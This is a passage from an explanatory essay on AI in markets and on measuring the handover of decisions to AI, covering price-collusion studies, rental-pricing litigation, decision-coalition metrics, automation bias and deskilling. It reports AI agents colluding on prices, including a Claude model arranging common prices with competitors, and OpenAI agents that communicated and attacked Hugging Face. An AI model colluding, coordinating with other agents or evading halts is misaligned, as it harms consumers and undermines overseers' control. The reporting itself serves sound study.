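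Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share at $100.00 just as news raises its value to $100.05. The dealer tries to cancel the offer while several traders try to accept it. Exchanges normally handle orders one at a time, so a trader who is a few microseconds faster than everyone else gets the five cents. The dealer has to charge everyone slightly more to cover these losses.

Budish and colleagues would instead collect orders for a fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then trade them all at one price. The dealer usually has time to withdraw the offer before the trade. If not, the traders who want the share have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards $100.05. A trader who is 10 microseconds faster has an advantage only if the news arrives so late in the interval that slower traders miss the deadline. With an interval of 100,000 microseconds, that happens about one time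 in 10,000, which is too rare for anyone to pay $300 million for the extra speed.

Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) measured the race in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. They used London Stock Exchange records that include failed attempts to trade, which ordinary data leave out. There was about one race a minute for a typical large company's shares, and most lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up roughly a fifth of trading volume, and six companies won more than 80% of them. Each race was worth only a couple of pounds, but if other exchanges resemble London, races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

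Exchanges have had little reason to end the race for speed because they earn money from it by selling fast data feeds and space for traders' computers beside their own. Budish, Robin Lee and Shim (2024) argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that an exchange that introduced batches might attract trade at first, but its rivals would then copy it and all of them would lose their income from selling speed. Taiwan's exchange, which had long traded in batches every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in 2020. The American exchange IEX delays orders by 350 microseconds, which protects some orders against fast traders, but it handles only a small share of American trading. A remedy that works in theory may still need a regulator to impose it if the people who run the market profit from the problem.

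### Software that learns to keep prices high

Pricing programs can arrive at prices that their owners couldn't legally agree on. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello had two simple learning programs sell competing products in a simulation. Each program tried different prices and gradually favoured those that had been most profitable. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

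With a production cost of 1, ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, and a monopoly would have charged 1.92. The programs earned about 85% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then raised their prices again over several rounds, which made price-cutting unprofitable. The share of the extra profit fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

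The programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle down, which would take over 2,300 years at one price change a day. A company could train its software in a simulation first, but its real competitors might behave differently. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes (2022) found that prices stayed much closer to the competitive level if the programs worked out what they would have earned at other prices. Both the market's rules and the design of the individual program matter here.

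In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied real companies: German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. In the 2020 version of the paper, stations with local competitors raised their margins by about 9% after adopting the software, while stations without competitors saw no increase. Where only two stations competed, margins rose by 28% if both had the software and not at all if only one did. Better demand forecasts should have helped isolated stations too, so this pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. The rise began about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in pricing, so some may be misclassified.

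Language models don't need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer told GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit in a market much like Calvano's. Within 300 rounds the agents were charging well above the competitive price. A reminder that lower prices attract more customers brought prices down, but they stayed above that level. Some agents' notes mentioned avoiding a price war. In a simulation that Andon Labs, a testing company, described in February 2026, a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to do whatever it took to make money from a vending machine. It contacted its competitors and arranged common prices.

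### Rules that bring competition back

A platform such as an online marketplace can make price-cutting profitable again by choosing which sellers customers see. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest (2023) tested this in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, using theory and learning programs similar to Calvano's.

Suppose two sellers each pay $1.00 for a product, charge $1.90 and split 100 customers a day evenly, so that each earns $45. If the platform shows only the cheapest offer, a seller that drops its price to $1.80 earns $80 that day. Its competitor then retaliates, and if both end up charging $1.10, each earns $5 a day. The prospect of this loss can keep prices high even when the platform shows only the cheapest offer.

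A stronger rule rewards a seller that cuts its price by letting it keep the prominent position for some time, unless a competitor offers a much lower price. Small retaliatory cuts no longer take its customers away, so it can expect to earn $80 for several days, which makes undercutting attractive. In the simulations, rules that took account of past behaviour in this way were more dependable than showing the cheapest offer. The platform did not need to know how the sellers' programs had learned.

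Customers see fewer products under such rules, which is a drawback if they care about variety. The platform also has to want lower prices. It may want them if they attract more customers, but a platform that also sells its own products, or charges sellers for prominence, has other interests. The results come from simulations, and sellers might find new ways to cooperate once they knew the rule.

American authorities have acted more directly against rental software. In August 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that it used confidential data from competing landlords to help them all charge more. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, 2024) estimated that coordination through such software raised affected rents by an average of about $25 a month.

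Under a settlement that the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage can't use competitors' confidential data to recommend current rents, and it can train its models on that data only once the data is at least 12 months old. It must also change features that discouraged rent reductions and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The terms apply to the information that connects the landlords, so they affect every landlord who uses the product. Their effect on rents will be hard to separate from the effects of changes in interest rates and housing supply.

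The settlement doesn't cover software that learns to keep prices high from public information alone. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that had used the same pricing software. It found that the hotels had not made an unlawful agreement by separately buying a product that did not share their confidential information. The programs in Calvano's experiment exchanged no confidential information either, so a rule like the one for online marketplaces may work better against them than a ban on sharing data.

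### What would an economy of AI agents need?

Rules for automated markets rely on conditions that may all be missing from an economy of AI agents. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, which can stop every trade in it at once. The exchange's clock puts orders in sequence, everyone gets the same warning when the price changes, and the exchange or a regulator has the authority to halt trading.

Even stock markets don't fully meet the first condition, as the events of 2010 and 2015 showed. AI agents can move between websites, private messages and payment systems in many countries. If one service paused them, their owners could send them to another. Common rules for the biggest services, like the common price limits CME wanted, would help, but they wouldn't cover agents that a company runs on its own computers.

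The need for a common clock is less of an obstacle, because services could record when each agent acted and collect offers in batches, as an exchange could. But many decisions don't come in comparable units. An exchange can trade a thousand identical shares at one price, while each job application or insurance claim in a batch still needs a separate judgement.

The lack of a common measure of harm is more serious. A 7% fall in an index is public within seconds, but no comparable number shows that insurers are wrongly rejecting more claims. Even a good measure needs different limits in different settings. When South Korea's exchange opened an evening market in September 2026, it paused trading in individual shares 1,637 times in four hours, about four times as often as in that day's regular session. Korea JoongAng Daily's *KRX after-hours market triggers volatility brakes 1,600 times on debut*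 explains that orders were so few that small trades could move prices sharply.

Somebody also needs the authority to stop the agents, and stopping has to be safe. Investors can usually wait five minutes to sell a share, but a hospital or an electricity company might not be able to wait that long for its agents unless people or simpler machines could take over. The flash crash pause worked, as far as anyone can tell, because buyers were ready to return. If companies have dismissed everyone who could do the work, a halt may only delay the agents' decisions without changing them.

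The market remedies apply best to large groups of agents under one operator. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had been running on OpenAI's own systems, so the company had the technical means to record their actions and stop them all at once. An automatic halt after the first few messages between the supposedly isolated agents might have prevented much of what followed, if the agents couldn't disable it.

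The remedies transfer least well to gradual disempowerment. When a market loses its buyers, the effect appears in the price within seconds, but companies can hand over decisions to AI systems for years while their prices fall and their customers are satisfied. A halt for that process would need a trigger other than price, such as the share of important decisions that people no longer make or can no longer reverse.

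## How can the handover of decisions to AI be measured?

A gradual handover of decisions to AI is hard to notice unless somebody keeps count. Suppose that each month a company hands over 2% of the decisions its staff still make. Each month looks much like the last, but after three years staff make fewer than half of the decisions they started with. Somebody who kept count could raise the alarm after one year, when staff had given up about a fifth of their decisions and could probably still take them back.

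It is less obvious what to count. An insurer uses AI when a claims assessor asks it to summarise a file but still decides the claim. The insurer delegates the decision when the AI's answer takes effect unless somebody steps in. The handover becomes irreversible or nearly so when the insurer can no longer take the decision back at a cost it would accept. By then it may have let its assessors go, redesigned its forms for software and cut its premiums so far that it can't afford to hire new ones.

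Using AI, delegating decisions to it, and keeping the power to take those decisions back don't always go together. An insurer can use AI constantly without delegating any decisions, or delegate every small claim but keep enough assessors to resume the work next week. Most published figures measure use, some measure delegation, and very few measure the power to take decisions back, which matters most for gradual disempowerment.

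### Counting who can decide

The most exact proposal comes from RAND. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, start from decisive coalitions, the groups that can settle a decision in the proof of Arrow's theorem. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any member left. They propose tracking three things:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or roughly which groups can settle which decisions
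- the size of the minimal coalitions
- their composition, meaning how many members are people and how many are AI systems.

Suppose a town committee of five decides on building permits by majority vote. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace people on the committee.

| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI | Average number of people per coalition |
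|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

With two AI members, the three people can still settle any question if they agree, and the AI members can settle nothing without a person. Once a third AI member replaces a person, the three AI members can settle any question if they agree, and the two remaining people can settle nothing without an AI member. The average in the last column doesn't show this shift because it falls by 0.6 with every replacement, and the number and size of the minimal coalitions don't change.

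Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which people lose this power. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. If the town automates some of the committee's work and abolishes two of its five human seats, two people can decide instead of three, although no AI has a vote. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the deciding group. If the town kept all five people and added four AI members, only one of the 126 minimal coalitions would be all human. With six AI members, the AI members alone would form a majority. In agenda control, AI shapes the options that people choose from.

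In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux suggest measuring how far a group still is from that state. A human dictator also fits this description, as does a committee whose five members must all agree, so the number of coalitions means little without their size and composition.

A count based on the rules can also miss the fact that some voters always agree. If the three AI members in the example are copies of one model and always vote alike, the committee still has ten minimal coalitions under the rules, but those three members decide every vote.

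In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons people might not recover from the end state. AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might lack the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be slow and expensive. The last two problems could arise much earlier, while people still held most of the votes. That is presumably why Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to track committee membership and also test whether they could restore human decision-making.

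### Who drew up the list?

Agenda control doesn't appear in the table. Suppose the town receives 20 proposals for an empty site, and an AI system picks three for the five-person committee to consider. All ten minimal coalitions are still made up of humans, but they can't choose any of the other 17 proposals. Boudreaux considers this the subtlest route, because people don't know about the options they never saw.

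A briefing can have the same effect without removing anything. An AI may settle a vote by describing the flood risk of one proposal over two pages and that of another in a footnote. Armed forces already face a version of this problem. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a study of software that advises commanders, argues that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Commanders under time pressure can hardly check the recommendations independently.

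European data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. The German credit agency Schufa argued that it only calculated scores, while banks decided on the loans. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. A register that listed only the person who signed the refusal would have missed that automated decision.

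The town could measure agenda control, which vote counts don't capture, by having people prepare the full list of proposals for a random sample of decisions. If the committee then chose a proposal outside the AI's shortlist in 15 of 50 cases, the shortlist would have changed the result about 30% of the time. To test an AI-written briefing, the town could give a second panel a briefing written by a person and compare the two panels' votes. Both tests take staff time and require people who can still do the AI's part of the work.

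### Automation and assistance

AI developers have the best data on delegation because they can see how customers use their models. Anthropic, which publishes the most detail, counts a conversation with Claude as automation if the user hands over a task and takes the result, perhaps after some corrections. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user works through the task with Claude, learns from it or asks it to check something.

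Augmentation made up 53% of conversations on the Claude.ai website in February 2026, up from 52% three months earlier, according to PPC Land. Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate more. In September 2025, Anthropic found automation in 77% of their uses.

The business figure had dropped sharply by February 2026. PPC Land attributes the drop to how Anthropic classifies workflows. Coding agents split a job into many small requests, which Anthropic (2026) labels as distinct tasks, so the figure can fall even while agents take on more work.

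The automation category also includes tasks that involve hardly any decisions, such as translating a document, where the text largely determines the answer. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) separately rates, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decides for itself. Translations score near the bottom and new apps near the top. Sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, scored 0.37 points higher on average than ordinary chats.

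About two-thirds of that difference arose because people delegated more of the work within the same kinds of task. A typical chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. How much people hand over seems to depend partly on the product, so a new interface could change the figure even if the model stayed the same.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to counting decisions. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and classified each by who had made it. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to build it.

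This is the best available measure of delegation, but it weighs all decisions equally, so running a command that deletes a customer database counts the same as choosing a file to edit. It also leaves out agents that work without a user in the conversation, which account for a substantial share of activity and presumably leave people fewer decisions. And if Claude proposes two approaches and the user picks one, crediting the user with the decision leaves out Claude's role in choosing the options.

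### How long agents work alone

The length of the tasks an AI agent can complete in tests differs from the length of the tasks people let it do, though both indicate something about its autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024 Claude could complete software tasks that take people four minutes, and that two years later it could complete tasks that take them 12 hours. These figures measure only what Claude can do in tests.

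Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and over 45 minutes in January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. A faster model can do more in less time, so shorter turns wouldn't prove that people had taken back control.

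The same study found that new users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from checking each step to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible for software, where people can run the result to see if it works, but less plausible for a medical opinion.

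Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by businesses' own agents. It found signs of human involvement in 73% of them and judged only 0.8% irreversible. The 73% is an upper limit, because Claude classified some actions as involving a human when none was involved. Human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%).

The 0.8% refers to single actions, such as sending an email, so it is no reason to worry less about gradual disempowerment. An insurer can reverse any one of its AI's rejections by reopening the claim, but it may no longer have the staff to reopen a thousand claims.

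### Who writes the code?

The best-known indicator is the share of a company's code that AI writes. Google's share rose from 25% in 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted as of May 2026. The wider industry is probably well behind. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Sonar in which 1,149 professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. Sonar's measure is broader than Google's, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

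Singh's *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says* quotes Google's full wording, which is "AI-generated and approved by engineers". The figure measures how much of the new code AI generated, not whether an engineer studied each change for an hour or approved it after a glance. Anthropic also has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude.ai, so it is useful, but AI now checks the code as well as writing most of it.

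The indicator also becomes uninformative as it approaches 100%. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that in October 2026 Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the percentage "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code. He preferred other figures. In the four weeks after Google introduced Argon, its newest coding AI, engineers submitted 30% more changes and had to undo about a third fewer, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. Four weeks is a short time for faults to appear. These figures also measure productivity and quality, which could both improve while a company's engineers understood less and less of the code.

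### Hours, hiring and opinions

Employment records are better evidence of whether a company could reverse the handover. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, employees' agents worked six times as many hours as the employees did. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Agent hours exaggerate the handover, since an agent can work all night without making an important decision. Reading time is more informative because it limits how much people can check.

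Anthropic is also training fewer potential successors. Junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of its new technical hires, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Anthropic is growing fast and can hire experienced people from elsewhere, but that wouldn't work if every company hired so few junior staff.

Other companies may be moving in this direction. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. Such a reorganisation may take years to undo, even though a company can cancel its subscription in a day. The interviews can't show how common this is because they covered only Anthropic's customers.

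Surveys can also show what workers expect. Anthropic linked answers from about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used it, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. But about 30% of the respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees, and only 12% were women. Survey results also depend heavily on the question. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that when Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025, they said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work, although they used AI for much more than that.

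### Government registers

Some governments publish lists of the automated systems they use. At the end of 2024 the American federal inventory listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, over twice as many as a year earlier, though it left out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in February 2024, but a parliamentary committee found that it held only 33 records in January 2025.

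Departments fill in these registers, so a long list may reflect honest reporting rather than heavy use. The registers also count systems instead of decisions, so a program that sorts the mail and one that rules on a million benefit claims each get one entry. To track delegation, a register would have to record how many cases each system handles, how often officials change the result and whether the department could manage without it.

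### Does heavy use take power away?

The essay *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that most of these indicators can't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If AI writes all the code, programmers may simply be getting more of what they want. A commenter compares this to a piano, which lets a composer create music that nobody could produce with their voice alone.

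Anthropic's data partly support the objection. Claude worked more autonomously for experts, taking about 12 actions per prompt compared with five for novices, and experts succeeded about twice as often. In the survey of 9,700 users, people who automated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They reported learning from AI as often as everyone else, though Anthropic concedes that this doesn't rule out a loss of skill. Boudreaux says his agency has grown because he can now build apps and simulations.

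The objection is right about individuals, but gradual disempowerment concerns people as a group. A programmer who directs ten agents may have more power than before, while programmers together have less because their employer needs fewer of them. Over a third of those surveyed saw a more than 60% chance that a junior colleague would lose their job within a year. Usage figures need other evidence beside them, but they are still worth collecting because a society that barely uses AI can't have handed much over to it.

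The essay suggests asking whether people can still predict what a system will do, because someone given a remote control for the universe with unlabeled buttons has great power in one sense and very little in another. The essay also suggests interviewing users and sending overseers examples they should reject.

### Overrides, reversals and weeks without AI

Boudreaux would track how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of task the AI handles. The override rate is the easiest to record but the hardest to interpret. The table shows three situations at an insurer, assuming that staff override the AI only when it is wrong.

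| | AI's error rate | Errors that staff catch | Override rate | Errors that get through | Planted errors caught, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1% | 40 |
| After the AI improves | 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 40 |
| After staff stop looking closely | 5% | 16% | 0.8% | 4.2% | 8 |

The override rate falls to 0.8% in both later situations, although one is five times safer than the start and the other is four times worse. Measuring how many planted errors people catch distinguishes the two. Anthropic reports that its staff correct Claude less and less often and treats this as evidence that Claude's code works. It may well be, but corrections would also fall if staff paid less attention.

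Another commenter on the essay points out that an overseer may notice an error but act too late, or not act at all, for example out of fear of legal liability. Inspectors should therefore follow a planted error until somebody corrects it, not just until somebody notices it.

Reversals on appeal show whether people outside the company can still change a decision, but they depend on who appeals. In 2023, patients in Medicare Advantage, the private version of America's health insurance for older people, appealed about 12% of refusals to approve treatment in advance. About 82% of those appeals succeeded at least partly, according to the health research organisation KFF, so insurers reversed only about 10% of all refusals. These figures include decisions by people as well as software. An inspector could re-examine a random sample of decisions, including those nobody appealed.

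A trial period without AI is the most direct test of whether the handover can be reversed. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day, and its remaining assessors can handle 300. After five days without AI, 3,500 claims are waiting. If the same trial a year later leaves 4,500 waiting, the assessors are handling only 100 a day, and the insurer has lost two-thirds of its ability to do the work itself. The insurer could run the trial on one region's claims to avoid delaying everyone's.

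Accidents sometimes test whether a company can work without its machines. In 2017 malicious software knocked out the computers of the shipping company Maersk. Its chairman later said that staff kept the business running by hand for ten days with only a 20% drop in volume. Maersk still had people who knew how to move containers. But neither a planned trial nor an accident shows whether a company could afford to work this way permanently while its rivals kept their machines.

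### Who would act on the result?

Moon and Boudreaux want policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military force and critical infrastructure. In the committee example, one such minimum would be at least one all-human decisive coalition. They also propose that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) include the composition of coalitions in its measures of AI risk. NIST writes guidelines but can't order an insurer to follow them. An insurance regulator could, but it would see only insurers, and no authority is responsible for the total across the economy.

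Boudreaux and colleagues are developing "agency audits" that would estimate how a new model affects human decision-making before institutions adopt it. In Canada, a 2019 directive already requires federal departments to score each automated decision system using a questionnaire, and a person must make the final decision if the score puts the system in one of the two highest impact levels. Because departments assess each system separately, they could still automate a hundred low-impact decisions whose combined effect is important.

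People start to work towards a measure once it has consequences. ETV Bharat's *Sundar Pichai Says 75% Of New Code At Google Is Generated* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that Meta links employees' performance ratings to their use of AI, so usage figures from such a company partly reflect what it rewards. A limit on delegation would push the other way, by encouraging companies to hire reviewers who approve everything. Anthropic warns against requiring approval of every action for a similar reason, though it also has a commercial interest in avoiding such rules. Planted errors are harder to game if the staff don't know which cases are tests, but someone other than the company has to plant them.

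Companies have already changed some decisions in response to indicators, mostly to adapt to the handover rather than slow it. Semafor reports that Snap cut its planned headcount as soon as AI was writing 65% of its code. Anthropic uses an early warning system to track which of its jobs are at risk and moves the people affected to other roles. Wilmers and colleagues don't claim that this reverses the decline in junior hiring.

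In 2024, the payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later it reversed course because of poor service, rather than any count of delegated decisions. Its chief executive admitted that the emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

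## Do human veto points keep people in control?

Measuring how decisions are handed over is useful only if somebody can still act on the result. A veto point lets a person or body stop an action before it takes effect, as when a doctor must sign a prescription written by software or a manager must approve an AI agent's payment. Governments and companies often respond to worries about AI by adding such a step, which they call human oversight or keeping a "human in the loop". How much control this step gives people depends on what the reviewer can see and do, and on what happens to a reviewer who says no.

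### A person who changes nothing

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives two versions of "Flash War", Critch's example of a war set off by a faulty warning system. In the first, two countries program their detection systems to retaliate with everything they have if they register an attack. One system malfunctions and everybody dies. In the second, each country puts people in charge of monitoring its system and publicly orders them to retaliate if they perceive an attack. The same malfunction misinforms one of the teams, and everybody dies in this version too.

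The people in the second version are present but have no control, because they rely on the detector's reports and their orders allow only one response. A second, independent detector and permission to wait would give them some control. But a threat deters an enemy better if nobody can call it off, so each government has a reason to refuse that permission. The exchange of threats is the same in both versions. Critch notes that a slower war would give people more chances to propose peace.

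Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had the control that Critch's characters lack. He was on duty on 26 September 1983 when satellite data indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm because he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable, ground radar showed nothing, and he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. His orders were to report, not to fire. His superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep his log properly.

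A working veto needs five things. For an employee who reviews an insurer's rejected claims, they would be:

- information that doesn't come only from the AI, such as the patient's medical records
- enough time to read it
- the competence to recognise a bad reason for rejecting a claim
- the authority to approve the claim
- no penalty for using that authority, such as a worse performance rating.

The veto can fail if any one of these five is missing. If each were present in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all five would be present in only about a third of cases.

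### How people treat a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it properly. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* by having students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed the recommendation in about 65% of cases, even though their instruments contradicted it.

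Experts do this too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

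These were experiments, and people may be more careful when a mistake hurts somebody. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found some evidence of this in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they didn't depend on the score alone.

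The human veto worked less well in Polish job centres. From 2014 the centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help each person could get. Staff could change the result but did so in about 0.6% of cases, according to the research group AlgorithmWatch. They lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors or assumed that the software was objective. These explanations suggest that the veto wasn't working, although a low override rate can also mean that the software is accurate.

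Employers can also discourage overrides directly. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length its algorithm predicted. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. UnitedHealth denied using the algorithm to decide what to pay for.

Using a veto more often does not necessarily improve decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm's advice on whether to release defendants before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, but the other 10% did better, so some judges had useful knowledge that the algorithm lacked.

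Ben Green (2022) drew on research of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies may even do harm, because officials can shift responsibility for a faulty algorithm to the person supervising it. Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is justified and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then have a say. A hurried agency could still cite a favourable experiment done under conditions unlike its own.

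### Ten thousand decisions a day

Suppose an insurer's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each one. The reviews take about 333 hours a day. If a reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day, the insurer needs 56 reviewers. Ten reviewers could spend only about 22 seconds on each decision.

Some reviewers have spent far less time on each decision. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed them off in batches. At that speed, one person could get through all 10,000 decisions in three hours and 20 minutes. Cigna replied that the process sped up payments and did not deny anyone treatment, since the reviews took place after treatment.

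The insurer could have a second AI system choose which decisions people read. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Do reviewers keep their skills?

Even a reviewer with enough time may gradually lose the ability to tell when the machine is wrong. The best-known evidence is Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues' *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). It compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced AI that highlights adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a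 relative fall of about 21%.

This is observational data, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The statistical uncertainty is also large, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But two other studies also suggest that relying on automation can weaken skills. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that school students who had practised mathematics with GPT-4 did 17% worse in an exam without it than students who had practised alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that they could still handle the controls well. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and deciding what to do next, and a person with a veto needs these mental skills more than manual ones.

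Two recent papers go from such data to theory. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe how human skill (H) and the share of work people delegate (D) affect each other. Both run from 0 to 1. Skill changes at the rate

α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first part is learning, which requires practice and is very slow for people who have almost no skill left. The second is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. In another equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate.

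In the simulations, people keep more than 80% of their skill as long as AI is less than 80% as capable as human experts. They keep about 59% when AI is 85% as capable, and only 16% when it is 90% as capable. Skill falls most steeply when AI capability is around 85% of expert level, though under other assumptions this point is between 82% and 92%.

The learning equation helps explain why the loss is so abrupt. Park and colleagues fitted α and β to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, which gave 0.013 and 0.004. With these values, if people always delegate the same share of their work, skill settles at about 70% of its maximum when that share is 50%, 30% when it is 70%, and 4% when it is 80%.

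Park and colleagues suggest requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI. In their simulations, people end up with 92% more skill than they would have without this requirement. With the school values above, practising on 20% of the work preserves almost no skill. Their simulations show a larger benefit, probably because they assume that AI can do only about 70% of tasks. The right amount of practice is therefore still unknown.

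The model's most alarming prediction is also supported by little data. For endoscopy, aviation and two other fields, the researchers used a single result to set the rate of forgetting in each field, so the model's match with those results can't test it. The school scores are a better test, but they may have fallen for reasons other than technology. By the paper's measure, GPT-4 passed the 85% threshold in March 2023, but nobody has yet documented a collapse of skill across the professions.

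*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), also a theory paper, is about knowledge that a whole community shares. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case, and people acquire both by making an effort to learn. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own software and may also post the solution where others can find it. If an AI agent fixes the bug, the programmer saves the effort but has nothing to post.

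Each person is better off at first. But general knowledge goes out of date unless people keep renewing it, and the less of it there is, the less people gain from studying their own case. If AI advice is accurate enough and people readily stop learning, the stock of general knowledge can shrink to nothing. The advice then becomes useless too, because nobody can put it in context. An insurer could not solve this by training its own reviewers, since they would draw on the same shrinking stock.

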